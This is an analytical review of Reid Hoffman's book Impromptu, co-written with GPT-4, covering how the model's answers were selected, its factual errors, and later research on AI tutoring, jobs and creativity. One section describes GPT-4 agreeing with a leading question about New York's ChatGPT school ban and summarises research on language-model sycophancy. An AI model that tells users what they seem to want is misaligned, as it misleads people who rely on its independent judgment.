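# Reid Hoffman's "Impromptu: Amplifying Our Humanity Through AI", written with GPT-4

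## How was Impromptu written, and what can its quotations from GPT-4 show?

*Impromptu: Amplifying Our Humanity Through AI* (2023) is a short book by Reid Hoffman, who co-founded LinkedIn and was one of the first funders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Hoffman wrote it with GPT-4, an OpenAI model that the public could not yet use. He typed questions and instructions to the model, included many of its answers in the book, and wrote his own commentary around them. The book discusses how such systems will affect schools, jobs, art, news and the courts. His main claim is that they will extend what people can do, provided people choose to use them that way.

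Hoffman announced the book on March 15, 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4. In the announcement, which Marginal Revolution's *First book written with GPT-4?* reproduces, he called it the first book written with the model as far as he knew. Dallepedia LLC published the book, which is available in paperback, hardcover and e-book, and as a free PDF. For a podcast version, Hoffman used Vall-E, a text-to-speech system, with a voice that Audible lists as "AI Reid". The book has an introduction, ten chapters and a conclusion. The chapters cover education, creativity, justice, journalism, social media, the transformation of work, Hoffman's own work, AI "hallucinations", public intellectuals and humanity's nature as a tool-using species.

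Hoffman had access to GPT-4 months before the public did. He dates his first striking result to July 2022, when he asked how many restaurant inspectors it takes to change a lightbulb and got a passable joke. In Fortune's podcast interview *Why Reid Hoffman believes A.I. should stand for ‘amplification intelligence’* (2023), he said he first got access in "July, August last year". By his account, he decided to write the book about a month before ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022. He also mentions research from early March 2023, so the writing took four or five months and went on almost until publication.

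The title page reads "By Reid Hoffman with GPT-4", and the book has a set of acknowledgments under each name. GPT-4's includes another lightbulb joke. In his, Hoffman thanks 24 people by full name for advice, feedback and expertise, including Chris Yeh, his co-author on two earlier books, but he does not say whether any of them drafted or edited passages. Readers can see roughly which words came from the model, but they cannot tell which of the rest are Hoffman's own.

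### The terms

GPT-4 is a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A user types a question or instruction, known as a prompt. The program calculates which words or fragments of words are likely to follow, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. The pick is usually partly random, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different days, as Hoffman warns in a footnote.

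Hoffman illustrates the mechanism with the Gettysburg Address. He writes that if asked for the fifth sentence, ChatGPT will almost certainly return a sentence from the speech, but probably the wrong one. He guesses it will be the ninth, because other writers quote it so often. GPT-4 numbered the first five sentences and then correctly gave the fifth. Hoffman calls even this a simulation of understanding. He tells readers that the model is not conscious and that he uses words like "knowledge" about it loosely.

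A hallucination is a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact. Hoffman dislikes the word but uses it, and his chapter on the subject is partly a defence. Three other terms are his own or ones he uses in a particular sense. "Amplification" is his claim that AI extends people's abilities instead of replacing them; he abbreviates "Amplifying Human Abilities" to AHA. A "copilot" is an AI that assists while a person directs and checks the work. *Homo techne* is his proposed name for humanity, because he thinks making and using tools defines the species better than the wisdom that *Homo sapiens* refers to.

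### How Hoffman quotes the model

The exchanges are laid out like an interview transcript, with each turn labelled "Reid" or "GPT-4". Many of Hoffman's prompts specify the form of the answer. He sets word limits, which the model sometimes exceeds. In the Creativity chapter he tells it to leave out caveats like "there is no definitive answer", and later he asks for prose less wooden than usual. Some answers may therefore sound confident because Hoffman told the model to leave out caveats.

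At least eight of GPT-4's answers are labeled "edited for length". Near the end of his conversation about schools, Hoffman says that its prompts and answers "were culled from several sessions", so what reads as one continuous conversation is a compilation. Elsewhere, prompts are missing. The Journalism chapter omits the questions that produced three remarks on why news still needs human reporters, and in the *Homo Techne* chapter GPT-4's turns often directly follow Hoffman's essay. The book also shows signs of an edit that he does not mention. In an imagined conversation between two economists, one explains that AI "is a branch of artificial intelligence", and the phrase "a AI system" occurs twice. Most likely, somebody deleted the word "generative".

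That conversation is in the Public Intellectuals chapter, where Hoffman selects most heavily from GPT-4's output. The chapter consists mainly of seven invented interviews. Elinor Ostrom and Friedrich Hayek discuss how AI might help groups cooperate, Galileo talks with Alan Turing, and two Zen masters born centuries apart conclude that a machine cannot compose a useful koan. Several of the speakers were alive when the book came out, including the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro, whose long speeches are also invented. Hoffman calls the interviews probabilistic and not authoritative, expects specialists to doubt parts of them, and says that each is one of "typically a dozen variations" that the model generated from similar prompts.

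If only one answer in six is good enough to print, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of twelve is good enough is 1 − (5/6)¹², or about 89 percent. A chapter put together by choosing from twelve attempts each time would therefore look much the same whether the model succeeded one time in six or nearly every time.

The Social Media chapter is a milder case. In four of its prompts, Hoffman asks GPT-4 for a total of 90 titles for videos by the YouTube star MrBeast, and he prints one title from each batch. He says these were the best and much of the rest was generic.

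Hoffman describes one of GPT-4's failures without quoting any of the output. He asked it what could improve schools at scale, arguably the hardest question in his Education chapter. He reports that by the time he had supplied enough context, the answers had become "drenched in hallucination and incoherence", so he turned to human experts instead. He deserves credit for mentioning the failure, but readers who wanted to know where and how GPT-4 broke down would have learned more from the omitted answers than from another competent list of classroom activities.

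### The question about New York's school ban

The quotations depend on how the prompts were worded as well as on which answers were selected. In the Education chapter, for example, Hoffman asked GPT-4 to summarise some benefits and costs of the New York City public schools' recent ban on ChatGPT. The reply listed three of each, without weighing the benefits against the costs. The ban might prevent misuse, protect privacy and preserve the human side of education. It might also deny students and teachers a useful resource, deprive the developers of feedback, and cut the city's schools off from wider trends.

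Hoffman thanked GPT-4 for its balance, then asked whether it was fair to say that it viewed the ban "as doing more harm than good". The answer began, "Yes, that is a fair summary of my perspective," then allowed for other views and recommended an open dialogue.

Hoffman introduced this verdict in his question; it was not in the first answer. Sycophancy is researchers' term for a model's tendency to agree with the user or to say what the user seems to want. *SyPS* (2026), a study of how much this tendency depends on the prompt, counts a response as sycophantic if it "uncritically agrees with, endorses, or validates" the user's belief or framing instead of giving an independent assessment.

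The tendency is widespread. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested 14 models on 42,000 factual questions under three conditions: the question alone, with a correct opinion from the user, and with an incorrect one. Users' opinions swayed every model, whatever its size. Phrasing made a large difference. Opinions presented as shared with the model ("we think") had the strongest effect, and those attributed to another AI had the weakest. *SWAY* (2026) found, across six models, that sycophancy rises as users commit more firmly to a view. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), researchers had already found by 2023 that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer.

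Hoffman's question resembles the "we think" framing and perhaps goes further, since it presents the opinion to the model as the model's own. Still, the 2026 experiments on framing used factual questions with right answers, whereas the merits of a school ban have no right answer. The experiments also do not show that this particular "yes" was sycophantic, since GPT-4 might have leaned against the ban however he put the question. Hoffman could easily have tested this by opening a new session, getting the same two lists, and asking whether it is fair to say that the ban does more *good* than harm. A second "yes" would have shown that the answer depended on the wording of the question, but the book includes no such test.

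GPT-4 did not always agree with Hoffman. When he asked whether LLMs resemble calculators and search engines, it replied "I partially agree" and explained where it disagreed. When he celebrated longer lives and smartphones, it replied that many people do not share in those gains.

In a good follow-up about the ban, Hoffman asked who was speaking when GPT-4 wrote "my perspective" and why anyone should care. GPT-4 described the source as "a form of advanced computational math" and did not claim to be free of bias or error. Given that description, the "yes" provides almost no evidence about schools. It is a sample of what GPT-4 produced after a leading question, so readers should not count it as a second opinion in Hoffman's favor.

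### The reply about the world's data

The meaning of an exchange in the Journalism chapter is clear, and readers can check most of it with arithmetic. Hoffman wanted to know how much information the world produced each day in 2022. He told GPT-4 not to "make stuff up" and to use real sources that readers could easily check. GPT-4 started from a forecast by the research firm IDC that the world would produce about 175 zettabytes of data in 2025. (A zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes.) It correctly divided this by 365 to get about 479.5 billion gigabytes a day. It then assumed straight-line growth from 2020 to 2025 and arrived at 374.4 billion gigabytes a day for 2022. Hoffman wrote that he had fact-checked the reply and that "it appears to be correct".

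The figure for 2022 has no visible foundation. A straight line needs two ends, and the reply supplies only the one in 2025. The missing end can be worked out backwards. A daily 374.4 billion gigabytes comes to about 136.7 zettabytes a year, and 2022 lies two fifths of the way from 2020 to 2025. If *x* is the total for 2020, then

*x* + 0.4 × (175 − *x*) = 136.7,

which makes *x* about 111 zettabytes. That number appears neither in the reply nor in Hoffman's comment on it, and the forecast for 2025 cannot supply it. Anyone who wants to confirm the 2022 figure must first find IDC's own total for 2020. The straight line is a doubtful choice in any case, because a quantity that grows by a steady percentage runs below the line in the years between the two ends.

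The reply ends with a false claim, that one exabyte (a billion gigabytes) is enough to stream Netflix for 86 million years. At one gigabyte an hour, a reasonable round figure for video, a billion gigabytes would last a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, so the reply's figure is about 750 times too high. Lower picture quality can't explain the difference. To make an exabyte last 86 million years, Netflix would have to send about three kilobits a second, roughly a tenth of the speed of the 28.8k modems that Hoffman recalls in his conclusion. The error is probably a mistaken unit, since 86 million years would be about right for a zettabyte, which is a thousand exabytes.

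Hoffman's argument doesn't depend on the comparison, only on the point that the world produces far more data than anyone can sort through. But he had asked for checkable facts and had checked them, and he still accepted a claim that one division would have shown to be wrong. That makes his assurance that an answer is right less reliable.

### The errors he caught

Elsewhere Hoffman shows and corrects GPT-4's errors. GPT-4 credited his co-author Ben Casnocha with *Bold*, a book by Peter Diamandis and Steven Kotler. It named Paul English, co-founder of the travel search engine Kayak, as a founder of TripAdvisor, and called TripAdvisor a blogging platform. It wrote that M-Kopa, a Kenyan solar company, was among the first to use AI to predict customers' needs, but Hoffman found no support for this in a quick web search. He also reports that GPT-4 invented details about his podcast, gave links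 that didn't lead to real pages, and made mistakes in a list of news stories that reporters had broken with the help of AI.

Hoffman already knew about two of those subjects, since Casnocha had written books with him and English had been a guest on his podcast. He had never heard of M-Kopa, so he had to run a search. One would expect this, because a reader spots false statements about friends and colleagues at once but has to look up the rest. But Hoffman told Fortune that he had produced personalised copies of the book and had checked only some of the model's additions. One copy went out with a music list that included three songs that do not exist. In the Education chapter, GPT-4's text includes statistics on teachers, among them a claim that replacing the weakest 5 percent with average ones could add $100 trillion to American GDP over eighty years. Hoffman does not say whether he checked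 these statistics.

The errors Hoffman names are therefore a minimum. We can't calculate an error rate from them because he doesn't say how many statements he checked.

### What a printed answer can establish

There is still a good case for the method. Reid Hoffman's website promises readers GPT-4's "strengths and limitations alike", and to a fair extent they get both. Few people had used the model in March 2023, and Hoffman gave readers long samples of its output, with most of the prompts and some poor results included. He calls one sample, a plan for marketing Casnocha's personal brand, "as generic as can be". Another is a scene that a friend of his, an experienced television writer, got from GPT-4. The friend found the dialogue terrible, but after he gave the model some firm instructions, it produced a plot twist about a kidney donor that he thought worth developing. The samples taught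 readers much more about where GPT-4 helped and how much steering it needed than an ordinary description of it as impressive but unreliable would have.

Each GPT-4 answer printed in Impromptu shows that the model could produce that text at least once after that prompt. This is enough to refute the claim that an LLM cannot write a sonnet or number the sentences of a speech. Claims about how often GPT-4 succeeds, or whether it does better than a search engine or a human assistant, require counts of attempts and failures, which Hoffman does not report. Most of the exchanges are also undated.

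Other people could have supplied the counts by running Hoffman's prompts many times, though not on quite the same model, because he used a version from before the public release. OpenAI has since withdrawn the public versions too. It retired GPT-4 from ChatGPT on April 30, 2025, but left it available to programmers, according to *Sunsetting GPT‑4 in ChatGPT (not in API)*, a notice on its developer forum. The March 2023 version went next. Make, an automation service, told its customers in *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026* that they could no longer select it from that date. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* then scheduled the June 2023 version to shut down on October 23, 2026. After a shutdown, developers can no longer use a model through the standard programming interface, although OpenAI says that some may be able to arrange dedicated capacity. Without such an arrangement, anyone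 who wants to try the reversed question about New York's ban will have to use one of GPT-4's successors.

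## What did the book predict for schools and jobs, and what happened?

Hoffman builds his Education chapter around two teachers who started using ChatGPT within months of its release, and he expects many others to follow them. Researchers have since run randomised trials of AI tutoring, some with GPT-4, so readers can check much of what he hoped for in schools. His forecasts for jobs are harder to check because he gives no dates or numbers.

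### Two teachers and a comparison with calculators

Steven Mintz, a professor at the University of Texas at Austin, required his seminar students to write their essays with ChatGPT. They brought their prompts and ChatGPT's answers to class for discussion. With each final paper, they handed in a log of their changes to ChatGPT's text, which would show if a student had added nothing. Mintz argued that if ChatGPT can do a job as well as a person, students should learn to do what it can't.

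Cherie Shields, a public high school English teacher, told the New York Times that she gets eighty essays at a time and needs about a week to return them. She said a student could get immediate feedback from ChatGPT, such as that an essay had weak transitions and no thesis. She planned to have students use those comments to revise their work. Hoffman thinks instant feedback, "even if imperfect", could transform English teachers' working lives.

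He then compares GPT-4 with calculators. In the mid-1970s many parents and teachers feared that calculators would make pupils worse at maths, but by 1980 the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics was recommending them at all grade levels. However, a calculator gives the right answer every time and leaves the pupil to decide what to calculate, whereas GPT-4 could supply the whole solution and could get it wrong.

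*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested how practising with AI affects the underlying skill, using nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in the fall of 2023. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on set problems, and then they sat a closed-book exam on very similar ones. The researchers randomly assigned classrooms to one of three kinds of practice. Some students had only their notes and textbook. Others also had either "GPT Base", a chat window much like ChatGPT, or "GPT Tutor", whose prompt contained the correct solutions, a list of common mistakes, and instructions to give hints and withhold the answer. Both programs ran on GPT-4.

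During practice, GPT Base raised grades by 48 percent and GPT Tutor by 127 percent. Students then took an exam without the laptops. Compared with students who had never had AI, the GPT Base group scored 17 percent lower and the GPT Tutor group scored about the same.

The preprint, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the grades behind these percentages. Students without AI averaged 32 points out of 100 on the exam, and access to GPT Base lowered scores by about 5 points. To compare results across tests, researchers usually convert such differences into standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around the average. The standard deviation here was 28 points, so the loss was about 0.2 standard deviations. On a bell curve, that would move a student from the middle of the group to roughly the 42nd percentile.

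Students' most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?" The researchers asked it that question ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, and it was right only 51 percent of the time. Even so, they concluded that its errors did less damage than the students' reliance on it. Students with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, though they had, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam when they had not.

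The calculator comparison may still hold for skills that people can safely give up. It was a poor guide to GPT-4 in 2023, because a student who relies on a tool that is wrong half the time needs the underlying skill to catch the mistakes. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but a student can also copy a correct answer without learning anything. The trial was limited to one school and measured only short-term learning. Co-author Alp Sungu told Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, that the team had tested "one tool with fairly simple prompt engineering".

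Mintz's essays are closer to an experiment at Middlebury College. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, with or without AI. The students then took tests without help, one immediately and one a week later. Those who had used AI scored higher on the first test and, by a smaller margin, on the second. The advantage lasted among students who had used the AI as a tutor but faded among those who had let it write for them. This difference is weaker evidence than the comparison between students with and without AI, since students who ask for explanations may differ from those who ask for a finished essay. Still, it favours Mintz's approach of making students account for what they did with the AI's text.

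Evidence also supports letting teachers like Mintz work out the details. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), which covers 7,200 students over three semesters, reports that students learned more when their own instructors designed the AI tools for the course, although their engagement and satisfaction did not change. Shields's idea is less certain, because none of these experiments isolates the effect of instant comments on students' writing, and comments save a teacher time only if she doesn't have to check them.

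### Scripted lessons in Africa

Hoffman's largest hope for education concerns poor countries. He describes Bridge International Academies, a chain of low-cost private schools in Kenya whose teachers read lessons from a tablet. Staff in Massachusetts wrote the scripts and revised them based on test scores, and the tablets recorded how fast each teacher scrolled. Hoffman asked GPT-4 how it could extend the system, by then renamed NewGlobe, to tens of millions of students in Africa and Asia. GPT-4 proposed to analyse the existing scripts and scores, generate lessons suited to local needs, and use speech recognition and translation to support teachers and pupils in their own languages.

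The case for building on Bridge depends on a trial by the Nobel laureate Michael Kremer and his colleagues. Hoffman writes that Bridge pupils learned more than three years' worth of material in two years. *Can Education be Standardized?* (Gray-Lobe, Keats and colleagues, 2022), the paper on that trial, used a lottery that had awarded 10,000 scholarships among more than 25,000 applicants. It estimated that two years at Bridge gave pre-primary pupils the equivalent of 3.48 years of Kenyan schooling and primary pupils 2.89. Hoffman's figure is therefore right for pre-primary pupils and slightly too high for primary pupils. He is also right that these gains are among the largest in studies of education in poorer countries.

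His explanation for the gains is less well supported. He writes that the key was "enthusiastic engagement from teachers", but Gray-Lobe and colleagues found similar gains under inexperienced teachers and those who knew little of their subject. Bridge also monitored its teachers closely, had them work longer hours than public school teachers, and paid them between a fifth and a third as much. The researchers tested all of this together, so their results cannot show what the tablets contributed or what a better script would add.

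Hoffman says Bridge's business model failed, but he does not mention the allegations of child sexual abuse at its schools. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's private-sector arm, had invested $13.5 million in Bridge's parent company. The IFC's watchdog, the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO), opened a case about the abuse in September 2020 and published its findings in October 2023, seven months after *Impromptu* came out. According to CAO's *Second Compliance Monitoring Report* (2026), the IFC knew of 23 incidents over the life of the investment and had failed to address the risk. An American inquiry in 2025 reached similar conclusions about a US government lender to Bridge, according to *Kenya*, a page by Inclusive Development International, which supports the survivors. By July 2026 the IFC had only a preliminary design for its three-year programme of remedies,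 and CAO rated the interim help for four survivors "Not Effective".

Hoffman could not have read the 2023 findings. They do not invalidate the test scores, but any account of whether to extend the model to millions of children should include them, because a company can track every swipe a teacher makes and still fail to keep pupils safe.

No one has tested GPT-4's plan for the tablets. The closest test of GPT-4 in African schools was an after-school program in Benin City, Nigeria, in June and July 2024. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) evaluates the program, which offered first-year senior secondary students twelve 90-minute English sessions. Students worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4, while teachers supplied the opening prompts and kept them on task. After six weeks, students who had won places by lottery scored 0.31 standard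 deviations higher on the final test than those who had lost. The difference was 0.24 on the English questions alone and 0.21 on the schools' regular end-of-year English exam.

The English results are a better measure than the overall score, which includes questions about AI and digital skills that the sessions gave students a chance to practise. Even the English results probably overstate GPT-4's effect, because the trial compares up to 18 hours of supervised English practice with no extra sessions at all. De Simone and colleagues argue that time with teachers cannot explain the gain, since tutoring in large groups usually achieves little, but they recommend a further trial to separate the effect of GPT-4 from that of the teachers. Many students also missed the final test, which was taken by 64 percent of those offered a place and 50 percent of the others. The effect remained positive after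 the researchers corrected for this.

The overall effect falls from 0.31 to 0.16 without Idia College, which had a third of the students offered places. The authors attribute the weaker result to the smaller sample. A smaller sample makes an estimate less precise but does not in itself halve it, so the programme may have worked much better at Idia than elsewhere.

A trial in Sierra Leone avoids the problem of extra time. Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covers 1,763 students in 48 maths classrooms. The researchers randomly chose half the classrooms in each school and grade, and asked their teachers to use Gemini, Google's model, in half of their normal lessons for eight weeks. All the teachers had the same training. Students with Gemini gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, which would lift a student from the middle to about the 60th percentile. The 95 percent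 confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be tiny or very large. Google was testing its own product, but it registered its plan in advance and hired an outside firm to write and run the tests.

Both teams also convert their results to years of schooling, reporting 1.5 years for English in Nigeria and 1.2 to 1.7 for maths in Sierra Leone. Bridge's gain for primary pupils was 0.81 standard deviations, over three times the gains in the AI studies, though it took two years. It converts to only 0.89 extra years of schooling because a year was worth about 0.9 standard deviations on the Kenyan tests, while both AI teams assume that an ordinary year of school adds only about 0.15 to 0.2. Standard deviations are therefore the better comparison, but still a rough one, since the tests differ.

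Hoffman wanted to help the poorest children most, but the trials are less encouraging on this point. In Sierra Leone, the benefit rose by about 0.2 standard deviations for each standard deviation of prior skill. A student who started one standard deviation below average gained an estimated 0.06 standard deviations, compared with about 0.45 for a student who started one above. Stronger and better-off students also gained more in Nigeria. Bridge's scripts, by contrast, helped the weakest pupils most. Adding an LLM to scripted lessons could therefore raise the average while losing some of the scripts' added benefit for the weakest pupils.

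### Whether students use the tutor

In Sierra Leone, students mainly sought a direct answer in only 5 percent of their conversations with Gemini, unlike the students in Turkey who asked "What is the answer?" Gemini was set up to guide students, and teachers planned the lessons and led a discussion after each session. Teachers also made sure that students used Gemini, and 69 percent reached the requested 12 hours.

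American schools have had more trouble with AI tutoring. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Randomly chosen students spent their daily remedial sessions using Khan Academy, an online maths programme, and its AI tutor Khanmigo, which coaches without giving answers. They gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. *One Click Away* estimates the effect of a full year of active participation at 0.14, but describes the gains as similar to those from Khan Academy without AI. One explanation is that students seldom opened the tutor and rarely discussed maths with it when they did. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tool was ready for any keen student who wanted a tutor, but that "the issue is that most students don't use it that way."

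Sal Khan, Khan Academy's founder, prefers the 0.14 figure, as he explains in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. The figure is a fair measure of what regular practice on his site can do, but it doesn't show that the AI added anything.

*Access is Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar problem among younger children, who had time set aside for an AI reading platform. Nearly half of those left to use it alone never did, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. Adding a human tutor to keep them engaged raised average use by one to four minutes a week. By contrast, *StudentBench* (2026) studied adults who wanted to learn. It randomly assigned people preparing for the GRE, the American graduate school entrance test, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, and found equal gains from the two kinds of tutoring.

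Hoffman's general claim about schools has therefore proved fairly accurate. He wrote that technology alone is not enough, that some education companies had paid for trials and learned that their products made no difference, and that the best school systems use technology to support teachers. Results were better where teachers shaped the work and the AI made students think. His optimism about simply giving people the tool has proved less justified, as the Turkish exam and the idle tutors in Tennessee show.

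### Fewer salespeople, happier lawyers

In the Transformation of Work chapter, Hoffman predicts that AI will eliminate some blue- and white-collar jobs while creating new jobs and industries. He calls for retraining and safety nets, and compares ignoring AI to ignoring mobile phones in 2007. He then discusses sales, law and management consulting.

Hoffman expects the sales profession to shrink. AI will research buyers, tailor pitches and follow up, so each salesperson will sell more, but "buyers only have so much money". Junior staff who make cold calls will be among those affected, while the people who remain will probably earn more. He is more optimistic about lawyers. He expects AI to take over the tedious reading of thousands of near-identical contracts, which may make an often unhappy profession happier. In consulting, he expects trouble for firms that pay young analysts to "turn the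 crank" and bill clients ten times their salary. Consultants who use the time saved to find unconventional insights will do better work.

GPT-4's answers were harsher. It predicted a "significant and direct negative impact" on the careers of salespeople, and wrote that junior consulting roles may become redundant and that even partners may become less essential. Hoffman remarks that it "sure isn't mincing words", but he had asked how AI would *negatively* affect both professions. For law, he asked which tasks AI could do better and then how it might *positively* affect lawyers' careers, but never how it might harm them. GPT-4's conclusion to the chapter contrasts job losses in sales with greater satisfaction in law, a difference that comes partly from the questions Hoffman asked.

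The argument about sales is partly sound. If each salesperson can handle twice as many customers and the amount of selling stays the same, companies need half as many salespeople. The number of jobs falls whenever productivity grows faster than the amount of selling. Higher pay is less certain because it depends on whether good salespeople stay scarce, and a tool that does the research and writes the pitch may let many more people do the job well.

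In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) gave realistic tasks to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, one of the firms Hoffman mentions, some with GPT-4 and some without. On 18 tasks that suited the model, such as developing and marketing a new shoe, those with GPT-4 completed 12 percent more tasks, worked 25 percent faster and produced work that graders rated about 40 percent better. Consultants who had scored in the lower half on an earlier task improved by 43 percent, and those in the upper half by 17 percent. The researchers also chose a business problem that required combining figures with interview notes and that GPT-4 tended to get wrong. On that problem, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer.

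Hoffman's forecast that GPT-4 would speed up consultants' routine work came true within months. His advice to treat the model as a research assistant and check its output also held up. Weaker consultants gained more, which counts somewhat against his idea that the best people will pull ahead, at least on tasks like these. The experiment cannot test his forecasts about the number of jobs, because nobody in it could be hired or fired as a result. To test those, researchers need to compare employment over the same period in occupations that are and aren't exposed to AI, since a weak economy also cuts junior hiring. Even then, Hoffman's prediction that sales will shrink would be hard to refute without a deadline.

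### How juniors will learn

Hoffman himself asked the chapter's most useful question, which is how the next generation of partners will learn their craft if consulting firms stop hiring graduates for basic research and analysis. GPT-4 suggested simulated cases, virtual coaching and personalised learning plans. Hoffman liked the simulations and thought AI could perhaps help, after some refinement.

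Bastani and colleagues had the same worry when they designed their maths trial. They note that people who hand a task to a machine can lose the experience of doing it, and cite the Federal Aviation Administration's advice that pilots limit their use of autopilot so that they can still fly when it fails. Their results suggest that a junior analyst who asks an AI for finished answers may do better work now but be less able to judge such work later. AI narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker students during practice, but the gap returned when they worked alone. The consultants' gains at Boston Consulting Group may also depend on having the AI, since that experiment measured their work with GPT-4.

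GPT-4's suggestion of coaching is reasonable given the tutoring trials, in which GPT Tutor largely prevented the harm and the GRE students learned as much from an AI as from a person. But a school sets time aside for practice, while a consulting firm with a client waiting has good reason to let the analyst take the quick answer. Firms would have to pay juniors to do some work slowly that a machine could do at once. It will not be clear whether they will do so, or whether simulated cases can replace years of real ones, until people who started work after 2023 are old enough to be partners.

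## What did the book predict for artists, writers and journalists, and what happened?

Hoffman expects AI to become something between an assistant and a partner for artists and writers, and to help news organisations work faster and win back readers. He knows many people in these fields see AI as a threat, so he opens his Creativity chapter with a story about one who changed his mind.

Hoffman told a musician who had won several Grammys that he had access to unreleased software that could write passable songs in the style of John Lennon. "Okay, I'm terrified," the musician said. Hoffman then asked him to imagine Lennon using the software himself, requesting three or four attempts at a song, keeping ten good seconds of one and a rhyme from another, and building something much better out of them. By the end, the musician wanted to know when he could have it. The story shows clearly what Hoffman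 hopes for, but it is weak evidence because the musician had only heard an investor in OpenAI describe the software and had not tried it.

### The kidney donor

The example of the television writer who got a plot twist out of GPT-4 is better evidence, because Hoffman prints the writer's prompts. The writer asked for a scene in which an engaged couple have breakfast on holiday in Spain. The woman has a secret, and the man wants to get it out of her without asking directly. In GPT-4's scene, the couple, Sara and Dan, spend most of their time telling each other how sweet they are, and then Dan asks, "Who is Paul?"

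The writer liked the question but thought a lover would be too predictable. He told GPT-4 to continue without using an affair, a hidden relative, a former boyfriend or a colleague. In GPT-4's continuation, Sara revealed that Paul had given her a kidney. When the writer asked why Paul was still in touch, GPT-4 answered that he had cancer in his remaining kidney and was asking Sara to help him find a donor.

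Paul, the kidney and the cancer all came from GPT-4. The writer supplied the situation and recognised the affair as a cliché, which a less experienced writer might have kept. He also saw how the twist could become a story in which Dan is the best match and has to give a kidney to a man he distrusts or risk losing Sara. His list of exclusions contributed a lot, because it left few ordinary reasons for a man to text an engaged woman that he misses her.

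### Fifty percent more productive

After the anecdote, Hoffman writes that in two studies, writers and programmers "both saw 50 percent gains in productivity" with AI. He doesn't name the studies, but they are almost certainly an experiment on writing with ChatGPT by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang of MIT, and a trial of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot by Sida Peng and colleagues.

Noy and Zhang gave writing tasks to 453 professionals and let half of them use ChatGPT. According to the version published in *Science* in July 2023, ChatGPT cut the average time by 40 percent and raised the graders' marks by 18 percent. Peng and colleagues asked 95 programmers to build a simple web server, and those with Copilot took 56 percent less time. At those speeds, the writers could do about 1.67 times as much in an hour (1/0.6) and the programmers about 2.3 times as much (1/0.44). Hoffman's 50 percent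 is therefore, if anything, too low for the gain in speed on these tasks.

The word "writers" is more misleading than the number, because Noy and Zhang's participants were professionals such as marketers, consultants and managers, who wrote press releases, short reports and delicate emails. Speed matters a great deal for that kind of writing, but less for a screenwriter, who can spend weeks finding out that a premise doesn't work.

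### More stories, more alike

Hoffman also asked GPT-4 about the worst effects language models might have on culture. It listed "homogenization and loss of diversity" first and predicted a market full of bland and repetitive work.

Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser tested something close to this in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024). About 300 people wrote eight-sentence stories. Some had no help, some could get one story idea from GPT-4, and others could get up to five. Readers rated the stories from the last group about 8 percent more novel than the unaided ones, and the least creative writers gained the most. But the stories written with GPT-4's ideas were more alike than the unaided ones.

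*Echoes in AI* (Xu et al., 2025) found a likely cause. When language models wrote many versions of the same story, the same plot elements recurred far more often than in stories by different people. If a hundred other writers had typed in the exclusions from the breakfast scene, some might well have got a kidney donor too. The television writer couldn't have seen this from a single session.

These results also complicate Hoffman's reply to GPT-4's warning that cheap AI work could flood the market and make it harder for artists to earn a living. Hoffman answered that "the good stuff will still be good stuff", and that true artists would use AI to make better work. Even if he is right, good writers will find it harder to stand out if AI helps weaker writers most. He was more realistic about GPT-4's suggestion that society should celebrate human creativity. He wrote that "festivals and ribbons"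 won't feed anyone and that artists will need new economic policies, but he doesn't propose any.

### Who owns the screenplay?

Hoffman asked GPT-4 whether OpenAI could claim a share of the money if someone sold a screenplay based on one of the model's ideas. The reply was no, with a reminder that the user must follow OpenAI's terms. Hoffman called this "legitimately, good news". He does not say whether he checked the terms, and a model is not a reliable source on its developer's contracts.

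The answer also leaves out whether the screenwriter would own the text. In a January 2025 report, the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone do not make a user the author of what a model writes, at least with the tools then available. People can still claim copyright in the parts they write themselves and in the way they select and arrange the rest. In March 2025 a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a copyrighted work must have a human author.

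Under these rules, nobody owns GPT-4's dialogue for Sara and Dan, but the writer would own a screenplay he wrote in his own words. Anyone can use the kidney twist, because copyright does not protect ideas. Hoffman can likewise claim copyright in his commentary in *Impromptu* and his arrangement of the exchanges, but probably not in the wording of GPT-4's answers.

### Training on other people's work

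Hoffman then discusses what happens "when GPT-4 uses artists". He quotes the computer scientist Ben Zhao, who told the New York Times that artists had become afraid to post new work online because image generators would learn to copy it. Zhao's team built Glaze, a tool that makes barely visible changes to an image's pixels so that a program detects a different style. If an image generator were trained on altered pictures by the artist Karla Ortiz, a user who asked for her style would get something partly like Jackson Pollock's. Hoffman calls Glaze a reasonable and creative response.

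Glaze has not proved dependable. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), Hönig and colleagues got around Glaze and similar tools with simple methods, such as enlarging the image with standard software. Writers never had an equivalent tool, because readers would notice changes to the words of a novel.

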